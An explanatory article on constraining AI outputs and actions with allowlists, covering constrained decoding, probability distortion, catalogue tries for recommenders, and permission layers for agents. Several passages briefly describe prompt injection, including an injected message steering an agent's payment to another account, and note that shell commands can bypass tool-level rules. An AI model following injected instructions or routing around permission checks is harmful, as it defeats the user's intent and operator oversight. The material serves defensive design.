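# Allowlists versus open generation as a way to constrain AI outputs and actions

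## What is an allowlist for an AI system, and how does it differ from open generation?

An allowlist for an AI system is a list of the outputs the system may produce or the actions it may take, with everything else blocked. Under open generation, the model may compose any text or action it can express, and its operators rely on training, review or filters to catch the bad ones. Engineers use allowlists to restrict a model to a few set answers, to keep shopping assistants to real products, and to limit which commands an AI agent can run or which websites it can visit. The protection an allowlist gives depends less on its length than on where in the system the check happens and how much each item leaves for the model to fill in.

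A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. *XGrammar-2* (2026), a paper on software for structured output, gives the standard account of each step. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, and a sampler picks one token according to those probabilities. That token is added to the text, and the process repeats. Nothing in this process limits the model to a particular set of answers, so a model that a bank uses to state its opening hours can also write a sonnet or promise someone a loan.

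A model's text becomes an action when a program around the model carries it out. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the sequence. The program gives the model a set of tool definitions, the model writes a structured request, the program executes it, and the result returns to the model, where it may influence the next request. The request is called a tool call, and a model that works this way is called an agent. In an example from *Server tools*, a documentation page from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, the call consists of a tool name, `web_search`, and one argument, a query about quantum computing. At that point the model has only written text. Other software runs the search afterwards and can reject the request instead.

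### Permission as the default

NIST, the US standards agency, defines an allowlist in its glossary as "a documented list of specific elements that are allowed, per policy decision". Each element, or entry, can be a reply, a product, a tool, a command pattern, or a web domain. A denylist, which NIST calls a blocklist, names forbidden elements and permits everything else. NIST's definitions of the two lists don't state what happens to unlisted elements, which is the whole difference between them. Another definition in the glossary covers unlisted elements with the phrase "default deny all or allow by exception", and also includes a clear and timely process for adding exceptions.

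The argument for refusing by default is older than language models. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder include fail-safe defaults among eight design principles for secure systems, crediting the idea to E. Glaser in 1965: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." They gave two reasons. First, designers of a large system will consider some objects inadequately, and refusing access is the safer way to treat whatever they overlooked. Second, a designer who forgets to grant a permission soon finds out because a legitimate user is refused, whereas normal use may never reveal a forgotten prohibition that lets the system grant access it should not.

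Both reasons carry over to agents fairly well. A study that Surapani and colleagues cite counted 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for one tool standard, the Model Context Protocol. No one writing a denylist could have considered each of them. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* that the 1975 principles should govern agents, partly because a language model blurs the line between data and instructions. The text an agent reads can steer what it does, so an attacker can hide instructions in a web page or an email, a technique known as prompt injection.

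The claim that wrongful refusals surface quickly is weaker here, because it assumes that a person meets the refusal and complains. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reply to an email with a named file from a cloud drive. If whoever wrote the permissions did not foresee that the agent would have to search the drive, a strict allowlist blocks the search and the task is left unfinished. This is a false denial, the refusal of something harmless because it is not on the list. When the agent works unattended, it may be some time before anyone notices.

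### Four designs

The smallest allowlists are short lists of permitted answers. Red Hat (2025), a software company, gives the example of a model that should reply "red", "blue" or "green". Under open generation, the model might instead write, "While I don't see color, I think green is a lovely option." A person can understand that reply, but a program that accepts only those three words can't use it. vLLM's *Structured Outputs*, documentation for a widely used program that runs language models, lists a `choice` setting that limits the output to exactly one of the listed choices. It relies on constrained decoding, which blocks, at every step, the tokens that would lead outside the permitted outputs. The three colours then form a closed output space, a set of possible outputs fixed before the model chooses among them. The model therefore has to give one of the three even when none is correct,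 such as when the question is about a yellow car.

A shopping assistant that can name only products in stock works on the same principle with a far longer list. *LEGIT* (2026) describes a system for the food-delivery service Uber Eats in which the model identifies each store and item by a sequence of five codes. The codes allow about $2 \times 10^{16}$ combinations for stores and $6 \times 10^{17}$ for items, but the catalogue uses only on the order of a million store identifiers and ten million item identifiers. Only about one well-formed identifier in $10^{10}$ refers to a real store or item, so the system has to check the model's output against the catalogue as well as its format. The list also needs regular updates because entries become stale when restaurants close and dishes sell out.

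An agent's allowlist usually contains tools and commands. Two modes of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, show how an allowlist differs from open generation. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the `dontAsk` mode refuses every action that would otherwise need a person's approval, unless a rule or an approval script has cleared it beforehand. The documentation's example for an automated test run permits one command, `npm test`, and a file-reading tool. In auto mode, the agent may attempt any action, but a second model reviews most of the consequential ones and blocks those it judges dangerous, such as mass deletion of cloud storage. Anthropic warns that auto mode "reduces permission prompts but does not guarantee safety".

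The word "allow" can be misleading in such products. Claude Code has "allow" rules in every mode, but their effect depends on the mode. In `dontAsk` mode, they act as an allowlist. In Manual mode, they let the listed actions run without asking the user, and most other actions that could change something go to the user for a decision. In a mode that skips permission checks, they have no effect. Such products often use denylists as well. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code evaluates deny rules before allow rules, so a prohibition overrides a permission.

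A browsing agent's allowlist contains the sites it may visit. Developers who give a Claude model Anthropic's web tools can supply either `allowed_domains` or `blocked_domains` in a request, but not both. If `docs.python.org` is the only allowed domain, the agent can consult the Python manual but can't visit a forum on another domain. Listing `example.com` also allows its subdomains, such as `docs.example.com`.

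### Where the list applies

The enforcement point is the place in the system where the allowlist is applied. Depending on the enforcement point, the same list can be an instruction that the model might not follow or a control that blocks anything not on the list.

The easiest place to put an allowlist is the prompt. One of the templates that *OverAct* (2026) tests on tool-calling agents reads "You may ONLY use the following tools for this request", followed by the tools' names. A developer can add such a sentence to any model's prompt in a minute. But it only shifts the probabilities of the next tokens without ruling any out, and models do not reliably obey it.

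Enforcing an allowlist in the decoder blocks tokens that would lead to an unlisted answer. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026), a paper on constrained decoding, states that this guarantee "concerns what the decoder can emit, not what the model prefers". A model strongly inclined towards an unlisted answer will still give a listed one, which may not be correct. Decoder enforcement is available only to those who control the sampling step, either because they run the model themselves or because their provider offers the setting.

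A tool gateway is a program that sits between the model and its tools. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) evaluates a gateway that uses the allowlist twice, first to leave unpermitted tools out of the list it gives the model, and again to check each call before running it. Because both checks happen outside the model, they work with any model, even one that is following an injected instruction. The gateway does not protect against an attacker who steals the key that signs users' credentials or plants a malicious description in the tool registry, or against an agent that hands work to another agent with broader permissions. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, guidance from a non-profit software security group, also recommends that downstream systems, rather than the model, decide whether an action is permitted. Its example is a shopping recommender whose database account can only read the products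 table, so the model cannot change a price whatever it outputs.

The operating system and the network form the layer beneath the gateway. UT Austin's *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of teaching slides on coding agents, explains that this layer matters because rules on tool calls do not govern the processes those calls start. For example, a rule can stop Claude Code's file-reading tool from opening the user's private keys, but a shell command can still read the same file. A sandbox makes the operating system limit which files the command can write and which network addresses it can reach, and these limits also apply to every program the command starts. A domain list attached to a search tool likewise restricts only that tool. An agent that can also run shell commands may reach an unlisted site by another route unless the network blocks the connection.

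The lowest layer is not always best. A network boundary is hard to get around, but it has little information to work with. It can detect that a program is contacting a bank, but usually not whether the payment is the one the user asked for. The gateway receives the tool's name and arguments, so it can apply a finer rule. Builders of high-stakes systems have good reason to use both.

### How much an entry leaves open

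Allowlist entries differ in how much they leave to the model. A fixed entry, such as the command `npm test` or the answer "green", leaves the model nothing to fill in. A parameterised entry has blanks, such as the recipient and amount in a payment tool. A general-purpose entry, typically permission to run any Python program, lets the model do almost anything.

*Decode-Time Grammars* offers a way to put numbers on this, at least for text. At each step $t$ of a finished output, let $M_t$ be the set of tokens that the constraint admitted. The measure, named free bits, is

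$$\text{free bits} = \sum_t \log_2 |M_t| .$$

A fixed string allows only one token at every step, so it scores zero. A choice among three colours scores $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6 bits, if each colour is a single token. A blank that accepts any text, with a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, scores 17 bits per token, so a hundred-token email body scores 1,700 bits. The score measures the number of choices but not their consequences. A blank for a ten-digit account number, written one digit per token, scores only about 33 bits, even though it determines who receives the money.

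A list with one or two entries can therefore permit nearly anything, most clearly when an entry is general-purpose. The UT Austin slides reproduce the instructor's own Claude Code settings, in which the single entry `Bash`, the name of the command-line tool, approves every command the agent might run. About twenty deny rules follow, against familiar disasters such as wiping a disk. The instructor tells students not to copy these settings, because deny rules block only what they match. A rule against one deletion command does not stop a script that deletes the same files. Anthropic also treats such broad entries as a hazard. When a user switches to auto mode, Claude Code suspends rules such as `Bash(*)` and `Bash(python*)`, because they allow arbitrary code execution, and keeps narrow ones such as `Bash(npm test)`.

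OWASP uses the term "excessive agency" for giving a model more power than its job requires. The usual remedy is to give it a more limited tool. In OWASP's example, an application needs to write its output to a file. A developer could give it a shell, which would also run any other command, or build a tool that only writes files. Google's *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* gives the same advice to Android developers. Excessive agency ranks third in OWASP's 2026 list of risks, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

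Even a narrow tool can be dangerous if the agent can put any value in one of its fields. Li and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a particular bill. The allowlist has to permit the payment tool. A message from an attacker then leads the agent to propose using the same tool to send the same amount to a different account. A check on the tool's name passes both payments, so an allowlist containing only this tool in effect permits a transfer to anybody with a bank account. Li and colleagues' system blocks the altered payment by requiring the recipient to come from the bill that the user specified.

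Even a fixed entry can allow more than it appears to, because the same command can have different effects. The command `npm test` runs whatever a project's configuration file defines as its tests. If the list also lets an agent edit the project's files, the agent could redefine the tests and run nearly any program without departing from the list. Anthropic's example for automated test runs avoids this by pairing `npm test` with a tool that can read files but not edit them.

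## How is a model kept to a list while it writes?

Constrained decoding applies an allowlist each time the sampler picks a token. The model first scores every token as usual. A second program then uses the text so far to mark every token that could still lead to a permitted output. The decoder sets the probability of each unmarked token to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one. The sampler then picks from the marked tokens.

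Suppose the permitted answers are "red", "blue" and "green", each a single token. The model's probabilities for the first token are 0.70 for "While", 0.20 for "green", 0.06 for "blue", 0.03 for "red" and 0.01 for everything else. The checker allows only the three colours, whose probabilities add up to 0.29. Dividing each by 0.29 gives 0.69 for "green", 0.21 for "blue" and 0.10 for "red". At the next step, the only permitted token is the marker that ends the output, so the model can't explain its choice.

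*GrammarRL* (2026), a paper on training models to write under such constraints, describes the rule as masking followed by renormalising. Let $p(v \mid x_{<t})$ be the model's probability for token $v$ after the text $x_{<t}$, and let $V$ be the vocabulary. The mask $m(x_{<t}, v)$ equals 1 if at least one permitted output begins with $x_{<t}$ followed by $v$, and 0 otherwise. The sampler then draws from

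$$q(v \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{p(v \mid x_{<t})\, m(x_{<t}, v)}{\sum_{u \in V} p(u \mid x_{<t})\, m(x_{<t}, u)} .$$

### Building the checker

For a list of fixed entries, the checker usually uses a trie, a tree in which each path from the root spells one entry. If the entries are "red car", "red van" and "blue car", the root has two branches, "red" and "blue". The "red" branch splits into "car" and "van", while the "blue" branch continues only to "car". The checker tracks its position in the tree and permits only the tokens on the branches leading onwards. Because it never has to search the whole list, a trie can also work for a shop with millions of products, each identified by a short code called a Semantic ID.

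A trie has to store every entry, which is impractical for ten-digit account numbers because there are ten billion of them. A regular expression covers them all with one short pattern. Software turns the pattern into a finite automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them. If each digit is one token, the automaton needs only eleven states, one for each count of digits from zero to ten. The checker permits any digit in the first ten states and only the end marker in the last.

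Many programs exchange data in JSON, a text format made of named fields. A JSON schema specifies which fields an object must have and what type of value each one takes. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) converts such schemas into automata by building small automata for fixed text, strings and numbers, then combining these into automata for arrays and objects, and finally for whole function calls. The automaton for an object with one integer field, such as `{"x": 12}`, forces every character up to the colon, then permits an integer, then requires the closing brace.

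A finite automaton can't track brackets nested to any depth, because it has a fixed number of states. Programming languages allow such nesting, so their checkers use a context-free grammar, a set of rules that can refer to themselves. For example, an expression may be a variable or a pair of brackets containing two more expressions. The checker is an incremental parser, which reads the output as it grows and rejects any token that would make a valid completion impossible. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) used such a parser to supply the set of allowed next tokens.

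The main complication, according to *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025), is that a model's tokens do not match the words of the formal language. One token may contain half a keyword or span two. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a small language with the operators `bvand`, `bvlshr` and `bvor`. After the model has written `bv`, the parser has not advanced, because no operator is complete. The lexer, a separate component that tracks individual characters, narrows the possibilities to those three operators. If the next token is "a", only `bvand` remains. The mask excludes "x" as the next token because no operator starts with `bvx`.

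Masking guarantees that the text so far can still become valid, but not that it will. Dang and colleagues point out that a model writing JSON could keep opening braces, each one permitted, until it reaches its length limit and leaves the output invalid. In their test on function calls, with a limit of 128 tokens, ordinary masking produced valid JSON about 95% of the time. They replaced it with a mask that also counts the tokens left and blocks any token that would leave too few to finish. Validity rose to 100%, and generation took 1.10 times as long as it did without constraints, compared with 1.08 times for ordinary masking. A trie of short answers does not have this problem as long as the limit exceeds the longest entry.

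### Structured output and closed output

Schema enforcement, which vendors often sell as "structured output", can leave parts of the output open, so it is not the same as a closed list. For example, a schema for a customer-service reply might have a `category` field that must be "refund", "delivery" or "other", and a `message` field that takes any string. The checker limits `category` to those three values but accepts any correctly quoted string in `message`, including an apology, a false promise of a refund or a paragraph of insults.

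A length limit makes the set of possible messages finite but hardly smaller in practice. To restrict the field to an allowlist, a developer has to replace the free string with a list of prewritten messages, or at least with a template whose blanks take values from short lists. The same applies to tool calls. In one of Dang and colleagues' examples, the model calls `get_weather` with the location "NYC". The function's name comes from a list, but the schema allows any string as the location, including the name of a city that doesn't exist.

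### How masking distorts the model's probabilities

Even when every output is on the list, masking can change how often each one appears. For example, a list might have two entries, "red car" and "blue car". The model gives "red" a probability of 0.6 and "blue" 0.4. It then gives "car" a probability of 0.9 after "blue" but only 0.1 after "red", where it would usually continue with another noun.

| Entry | First token | Second token | Product | Masking | Model's own odds, given the list |
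|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red car | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 60% | 14% |
| blue car | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 40% | 86% |

Both "red" and "blue" can begin a listed entry, so the mask leaves their probabilities at 0.6 and 0.4. After either word, "car" is the only permitted token, so rescaling raises its probability to 1, from 0.1 after "red" and from 0.9 after "blue". Masking therefore yields "red car" 60% of the time. Under open generation, the model would write "red car" with probability 0.06 and "blue car" with probability 0.36, which are 14% and 86% of their combined total. *AdapTrack* (2025) sets the goal that any two permitted outputs should keep the odds that the unconstrained model gives them. Here the odds of "red car" to "blue car" are 1 to 6, and masking changes them to 3 to 2.

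Turning off randomness doesn't help. A decoder that always takes the most likely permitted token starts with "red" and must then write "car", although "blue car" is a far more likely entry. The error occurs because the mask is only zero or one for each token. It shows that "red" can lead to a listed entry, but not how unlikely the model is to complete that entry.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, gave the problem its formal statement. They define the expected future grammaticality of a prefix, $c(x_{\le t})$, as the probability that the model, left to write freely from there, would end with a permitted output. Sampling without distortion means weighting each token by this number instead of by zero or one:

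$$q^{*}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\, c(x_{\le t}) .$$

In the car example, $c$ is 0.1 after "red" and 0.9 after "blue", so the weights for the first token are 0.06 and 0.36, as they should be. Masking is harmless when $c$ is about the same for every permitted token, because $c$ then cancels out of the formula. This is roughly the case when the prompt already sets out the list and the model would nearly always follow it anyway.

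Park and colleagues showed the effect on a real model with a deliberately awkward grammar that permits only 00000 and the five-digit binary strings that start with 1. They asked the model for a binary string ending in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time without constraints but only 30% of the time with masking. The masked model began with 0 about half the time, and the grammar then allowed only 00000, which breaks the instruction. Özgü and colleagues analyze the same grammar for a model that assigns equal probability to 0 and 1 at every step. Each of the 17 permitted strings should then have a probability of 1/17, but masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2.

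### Repairing the distortion

The simplest fix is to let the model write freely and discard any output that isn't on the list. In the car example this succeeds 42% of the time, so it takes between two and three attempts on average. With a strict grammar and a long output, it might take millions. For a short list, another exact method is to have the model score every entry in full and then choose among them according to those scores. That is practical for three colours, but a grammar usually allows far too many sentences to score.

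Park and colleagues' fix, ASAp, starts with ordinary masking and adjusts its weights after each sample. If the first output is "red car", the program records that only a tenth of the probability after "red" went to continuations on the list. For the next sample, it lowers the weight of "red" from 0.6 to 0.06, while "blue", still untried, keeps 0.4. The chance of "red car" drops from 60% to 13%, close to the correct 14%, and one sample of "blue car" removes the remaining error. Park and colleagues prove that the estimates converge on the true values as the number of samples grows.

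On realistic grammars, ASAp can take a very long time to converge. The researchers ran 2,000 samples on each of 36 problems with Mistral-7B, a small open model. On one string-editing problem, ASAp wrote a correct program 1,588 times and masking 12 times. On another, ASAp converged slowly and masking happened to favour the likeliest output, so ASAp was correct 69 times and masking 363 times. The researchers acknowledge that ASAp had no strong effect on which problems the model solved. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that ASAp can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge, and proposes repeatedly revising valid outputs until they follow the right distribution.

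Two papers from 2026 estimate $c$ in advance. Dang and colleagues train a small statistical model to imitate the language model and combine it with the automaton to estimate how likely each prefix is to finish on the list. They also keep several partial outputs and drop the unpromising ones. On 1,000 function-calling tasks with 16 partial outputs, accuracy rose from 69.7% with ordinary masking to 71.5% with the smallest version of their estimator. Some of that gain comes from outputs that masking had left unfinished. Generation took about three times as long as it does without constraints. The gain of about two points is useful, but many developers would not accept that slowdown to get it.

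Özgü and colleagues' method, SHIM, needs much less computation. They take 1,000 unconstrained outputs, record the states of the parser and lexer at every step, and train a small classifier to predict whether the output will turn out valid. The classifier's estimate then adjusts the masked probabilities. Across 14 grammars, SHIM brought the output distribution four to five times closer to the correct one than masking did, by a standard measure of divergence, and took at most 1.25 times as long. Results on four database queries were more mixed, and plain masking remained the closest to the correct distribution on one. *GrammarRL* instead trains the language model with the mask in place, rewarding it for good complete outputs.

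These repairs change only how often each output appears, not which outputs are possible. Those frequencies are relevant to the continuing dispute over whether constraints make models less accurate.

### Web API calls under constraint

Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations via Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested masking on code that calls web APIs. A web API lets a program send requests to an online service such as Slack or Google Calendar. Its published specification lists the endpoints, each a web address combined with a method such as "get" or "post", and the arguments each endpoint accepts. The specification amounts to an allowlist of parameterised entries.

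Their software translates a specification into regular expressions that narrow the choice in stages. Once the model has written a method, it can write only addresses that support that method. The address limits the arguments, and an argument's name limits the type of its value. The patterns also prevent the model from giving an argument twice or closing the call before all required arguments are present. The patterns were easy to get wrong. Details such as an escaped quotation mark could let through output that the patterns were meant to block, and this happened in the experiments, so the researchers built 125 test cases to check the patterns.

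They ran 24 open models on 395 synthetic tasks covering four APIs and 28 tasks from real code on GitHub. In one set-up the model wrote the whole call, and in the other it received the correct endpoint and filled in only the arguments. The average results on the synthetic tasks were as follows.

| | Whole call, open | Whole call, constrained | Arguments only, open | Arguments only, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
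| Endpoint or argument not in the specification | 31% | 0% | 39% | 0% |
| Code that runs | 92% | 81% | 98% | 85% |
| Correct call | 13% | 28% | 26% | 57% |

The constraint removed every invented address, method and argument, and roughly doubled correctness. The improvement on whole calls is larger than the table shows, because the averages exclude models that produced no working code. Most of the Qwen2.5-Coder and Llama 3.1 models produced none without the constraint but wrote working calls with it.

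Even so, 72% of the constrained whole calls were wrong. A call can use a real endpoint that doesn't do what the user asked, or the right argument with the wrong value. In one task, the model had to save project 778899 as a template, but a call that names a different project also satisfies the specification. When the model passes a variable instead of writing out a value, the patterns can't restrict what the variable contains. The share of code that ran also fell, and Maninger and colleagues suggest that the distortion of probabilities may be the cause.

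They compared the constraint with a gentler method, retrieving the relevant parts of the specification and adding them to the prompt. On the synthetic tasks, retrieval cut invented endpoints by 82% and invented arguments by 60%. It also led models to add optional arguments that nobody had asked for, such as a debugging setting that appears throughout the documentation of Asana, a project-management service. Combining the two methods produced the best single scores, 67% for whole calls and 73% for arguments only.

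Maninger and colleagues recommend constrained decoding "unconditionally" for this kind of task. In their real-world tests, 6 of the 23 models that could use the constraint did worse with it on whole calls, although with only 28 tasks, a single changed answer moves a score by more than three points. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones probably invent fewer endpoints even without the constraint. The zeros in the table follow from the patterns, so they do not depend on the model's skill. The constraint slowed this prototype from about 30 tokens a second to between 7 and 10, but better-engineered checkers can run with almost no delay.

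### Diffusion language models

The masking described so far relies on the model writing from left to right. A diffusion language model instead starts with a row of blank positions and fills them over several rounds, often many at a time. It chooses each token in a round independently, so a checker that looks at one position at a time can allow tokens that are invalid together. Dang and Ermon (2026), in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, illustrate this with two-character numbers. Both "1." and ".1" are valid, so a full stop is acceptable in either position, but a model that picks it in both writes "..", which is not a number.

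*Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars* (2025) presented the first method that could constrain diffusion LLMs to languages like C++ and JSON. The model proposes a token, and a checker accepts it only if the remaining blanks can still be filled to make the whole text valid. *Lookahead-then-Verify* (2026) also works with context-free grammars. Dang and Ermon object that both methods may have to reject many proposals, so they can't guarantee a valid output within a fixed number of attempts.

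Their own method works with finite automata instead of the more expressive context-free grammars, but it never has to reject an output. Every valid output of a given length is a path through the automaton. The program weights each step of a path by the model's probability for that token in that position, then works backwards from the end to add up the weight of all valid ways to finish from each state. It uses those totals to sample complete valid texts in proportion to their weights. If "1" and "." are equally likely in both positions, choosing each token independently produces the invalid ".." a quarter of the time, while the new method produces "1.", ".1" and "11" a third of the time each.

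Working through the positions one after another more than doubled the running time. Dang and Ermon therefore split the text in half, then split each half again, so that a graphics processor could handle the pieces in parallel. This reduced the overhead to 4%.

They tested the method on two open diffusion models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B. On a set of function calls collected from real users, the constraint raised Dream's accuracy from 63.9% to 71.5% when the model always chose the most likely token. With random sampling, accuracy rose from 22.3% to 69.0%, mostly because the unconstrained model's output had been malformed. The gains were largest where format had been the main obstacle. On small Sudoku puzzles, a constraint that enforced only the grid format and the given digits, not the rules of Sudoku, raised Dream's accuracy from 36.4% to 92.4%. On school mathematics problems, where the constraint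 governed only the notation of formulas, accuracy rose from 39.9% to 40.2%.

Dang and Ermon acknowledge that their method could help someone generate well-formed but malicious tool calls or database queries. The method's correction of the probabilities is exact only within a single round, and only for automata in which each valid text has a single path. Conditioning the whole sequence of rounds on the list remains intractable, so the finished outputs can still appear in different proportions than they would from the unconstrained model.

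## How do recommender assistants keep to items that exist and are available?

Older recommender systems can't invent a product because they choose from a fixed list of candidates. As Hou, Wu and colleagues explain in *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025), these systems score how well each candidate suits the user and return the items with the highest scores. A generative recommender writes its recommendation token by token. That lets it discuss films or toys in ordinary language and use what it learned about them in training, but nothing in this process stops it from writing a plausible title for a product that doesn't exist.

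In *Eliminating Out-of-Domain Recommendations in LLM-based Recommender Systems*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave language models a user's recent history and asked each model for ten recommendations from a catalogue of games, films or toys. The table gives the share of recommendations that were not in the catalogue.

| | Games | Films | Toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, writing freely | 16% | 61% | 90% |
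| Llama 3, writing freely | 15% | 53% | 91% |
| Llama 3 trained on recommendations, writing freely | 2% | 17% | 36% |
| The same trained model with a trie of titles | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Some of these items were probably real products missing from the catalogue, but a customer still couldn't buy them from that shop. GPT-4o and Llama 3 date from 2024, and newer models can probably name more titles. Their training data still can't include what a shop has in stock today.

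### Matching, filtering and training

Grounding after generation lets the model write freely and then replaces its text with the nearest real item. An embedding model turns the suggestion and every catalogue entry into lists of numbers, giving similar texts similar numbers, and the system returns the entry closest to the suggestion. BIGRec, one of the systems that Liao and colleagues tested, works this way and recommended only items in the catalogue. The closest entry can still be a poor substitute. If the model suggests a board game that the shop has never sold, the customer gets the most similar item in the catalogue, even if it is very different.

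Liao and colleagues also compared matching with a trie on the same underlying model. Their matching version searched for the item nearest to the model's internal state, rather than to the text it generated. With matching, the ten recommendations included the item the user actually chose next in 6.0% of cases for games, 11.5% for films and 6.0% for toys. With a trie of shortened titles, the figures were 8.7%, 14.7% and 6.6%, a clear advantage for games and films and a small one for toys.

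Another option is to check finished suggestions against the catalogue and discard the ones that fail. Customers then see only real items. However, Su, Heldt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vectorizing the Trie* that a model could use its whole computing budget on invalid items and leave no recommendations. To fill a list reliably, a system that filters afterwards has to generate far more candidates than it needs, according to Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroGR*.

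Developers can also reward a model for valid output during training. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a video recommender trained with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to scores for its outputs. This training significantly increased the number of generated identifiers that matched no video, because it had pushed the probabilities of some valid identifiers down to the level of invalid ones. The developers added a separate reward for valid identifiers to counter this.

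Training can make invalid items rare. *Unleashing the Native Recommendation Potential* (2026) reports a model that generates valid identifiers more than 99% of the time. But if 1% of items are invalid and the errors are independent, nearly 10% of ten-item lists will contain at least one invalid item. Unlike matching, filtering or a trie, training alone does not guarantee that every item is in the catalogue.

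A shop can also update a trie without changing the model. *GrocLM* (2026) describes a grocery recommender that uses a trie when predicting product categories. Its developers add a new category by updating the trie, without retraining the model.

### Semantic IDs

Product titles make awkward entries for a trie because they can be long, and two products may share one. Large systems often give each item a Semantic ID instead, a short sequence of codes computed from the item's description. The usual method starts with an embedding of the item, a vector $\mathbf{z}$, and describes it in successively finer steps. Each step has a codebook, a numbered list of reference vectors. The program picks the reference vector nearest to what remains of the item's vector, records its number as the next code, and subtracts it:

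$$\mathbf{r}_1 = \mathbf{z}, \qquad y_d = \arg\min_k \lVert \mathbf{r}_d - \mathbf{e}^{(d)}_k \rVert, \qquad \mathbf{r}_{d+1} = \mathbf{r}_d - \mathbf{e}^{(d)}_{y_d} .$$

Suppose an item's vector were the single number 7.3. The first codebook contains 0, 5 and 10. The nearest is 5, the second entry, which leaves 2.3. The second codebook contains −2, 0 and 2. The nearest to 2.3 is 2, the third entry, so the item's Semantic ID is (2, 3). An item at 4.9 gets (2, 2), with the same first code, as similar items tend to have. An item at 6.8 also gets (2, 3), so one ID can stand for several items. Some systems add an extra code to tell them apart, while others pick one of them, such as the most popular.

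The shared codes help a model apply what it has learned about one item to others like it. De Nadai, D'Amico and colleagues tested this in *A Unified Language Model for Large Scale Search, Recommendation, and Reasoning* (2026), using a Spotify catalogue of more than ten million podcasts, audiobooks and artists. When they shuffled the codes among the items, so that similar items no longer had similar codes, the model found the right item 59.7% less often.

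To recommend several items, a system normally uses beam search, which extends many partial IDs at once and keeps the most promising. The system can avoid the distortion that masking causes by ranking partial IDs by the model's original probabilities and using the trie only to remove invalid ones. In the earlier example of two cars, it would keep both "red" and "blue" after the first step, then correctly rank "blue car" (0.36) above "red car" (0.06).

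The drawback is that the model has to score every code, including those the trie will reject. In one industrial catalogue that Yang and colleagues examined, only 14% of the scores for the second code were for valid continuations, and only 0.05% for the fifth. Their system removes invalid codes before scoring. This made the step up to 9.9 times as fast, but it also rescales the probabilities. On a public set of film ratings, the two methods returned the same items 99.9% of the time, so the rescaling seems to matter little for recommendations of this kind.

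### A pizza search on Uber Eats

A catalogue trie can keep every item real and still produce a useless page. *LEGIT* uses the example of a customer who searches for "pizza" on Uber Eats. The model writes the whole results page in one pass, with twenty stores and five items under each. The page has to follow four rules:

1. Every store and every item exists in the catalogue.
2. Each store can deliver to the customer and sells the items listed under it.
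3. The page never repeats a store, and a store's list never repeats an item.
4. The page contains at most one store from each chain.

Only the first rule stays the same for every search. The eligible stores depend on the customer's location, so they change with each request. They also change as the model writes. Once the model lists a branch of a pizza chain, the third rule excludes that branch and the fourth excludes the chain's other branches. The store it chooses also determines which items it can list next.

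Uber's engineers tried three ways of using general grammar-constraint software to restrict output to real combinations of item codes, and none was practical. An exact grammar needed around ten million rules and would not compile. A simplified grammar accepted every combination of codes, real or not. A third version enforced the rules correctly but was about 100 times slower.

Their solution keeps one trie for stores and one for items, along with three indexes: which stores deliver to each area of the map, which items each store sells, and which chain each store belongs to. Let $v$ be the model's current position in a trie, $E$ the set of entries eligible for this request, and $S$ the set of entries that the page has already used or ruled out. The permitted next codes are

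$$L = \{\, c \in \text{children}(v) : \text{leaves}(c) \cap (E \setminus S) \neq \emptyset \,\} ,$$

where the leaves of a branch are the complete identifiers beneath it. In other words, a code is permitted if at least one eligible, unused entry lies further along that branch.

Comparing whole sets at every step would be slow, so the system numbers all the leaves in order. The leaves under any branch form an unbroken range, and the system only has to count the eligible and used ones in that range. Suppose a trie has five stores, with stores 0 to 2 on one branch and 3 and 4 on another. Stores 1, 2 and 4 deliver to the customer, and the page already contains 1 and 2. The first branch has two eligible stores and both are used, so the system blocks it. The second branch has one eligible store, which is unused, so it stays open. Counting ahead prevents the model from starting an identifier that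 it cannot finish.

*LEGIT* tested these parts by removing them. Without the indexes for delivery areas and menus, 99.7% of stores could not deliver to the customer, and none of the items were on their store's menu. Without the record of what the page had used, 82.5% of stores were repeats. With the tries, indexes and record all removed, none of the stores existed, since only about one well-formed identifier in $10^{10}$ is real. Those pages still looked well formed, with all twenty slots filled and hardly any repeats.

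With everything in place, a separate check of 2.4 million stores and 11.9 million items on the generated pages found no violation of the first three rules. The check did not cover the chain rule or the step from an identifier to an actual item. About ten items share each item ID, and the system permits an ID if any of them is eligible, so later software has to pick an eligible one. The check also tested availability only by delivery area. Uber was still developing a filter for whether customers can order from a store.

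With the first version of the constraint, each token took about 5 times as long to produce as it would without constraints. Little of that time went to computation. The graphics processor was idle most of the time, apparently because it and the main processor kept waiting for each other. The fastest of the 36 versions searches the trie on the main processor while the graphics processor runs the model, which cut the time per token to about 1.7 times the unconstrained time. These figures are for light traffic and one small model. The study measured speed and validity, but not whether customers liked the recommendations.

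### Fresh videos on YouTube

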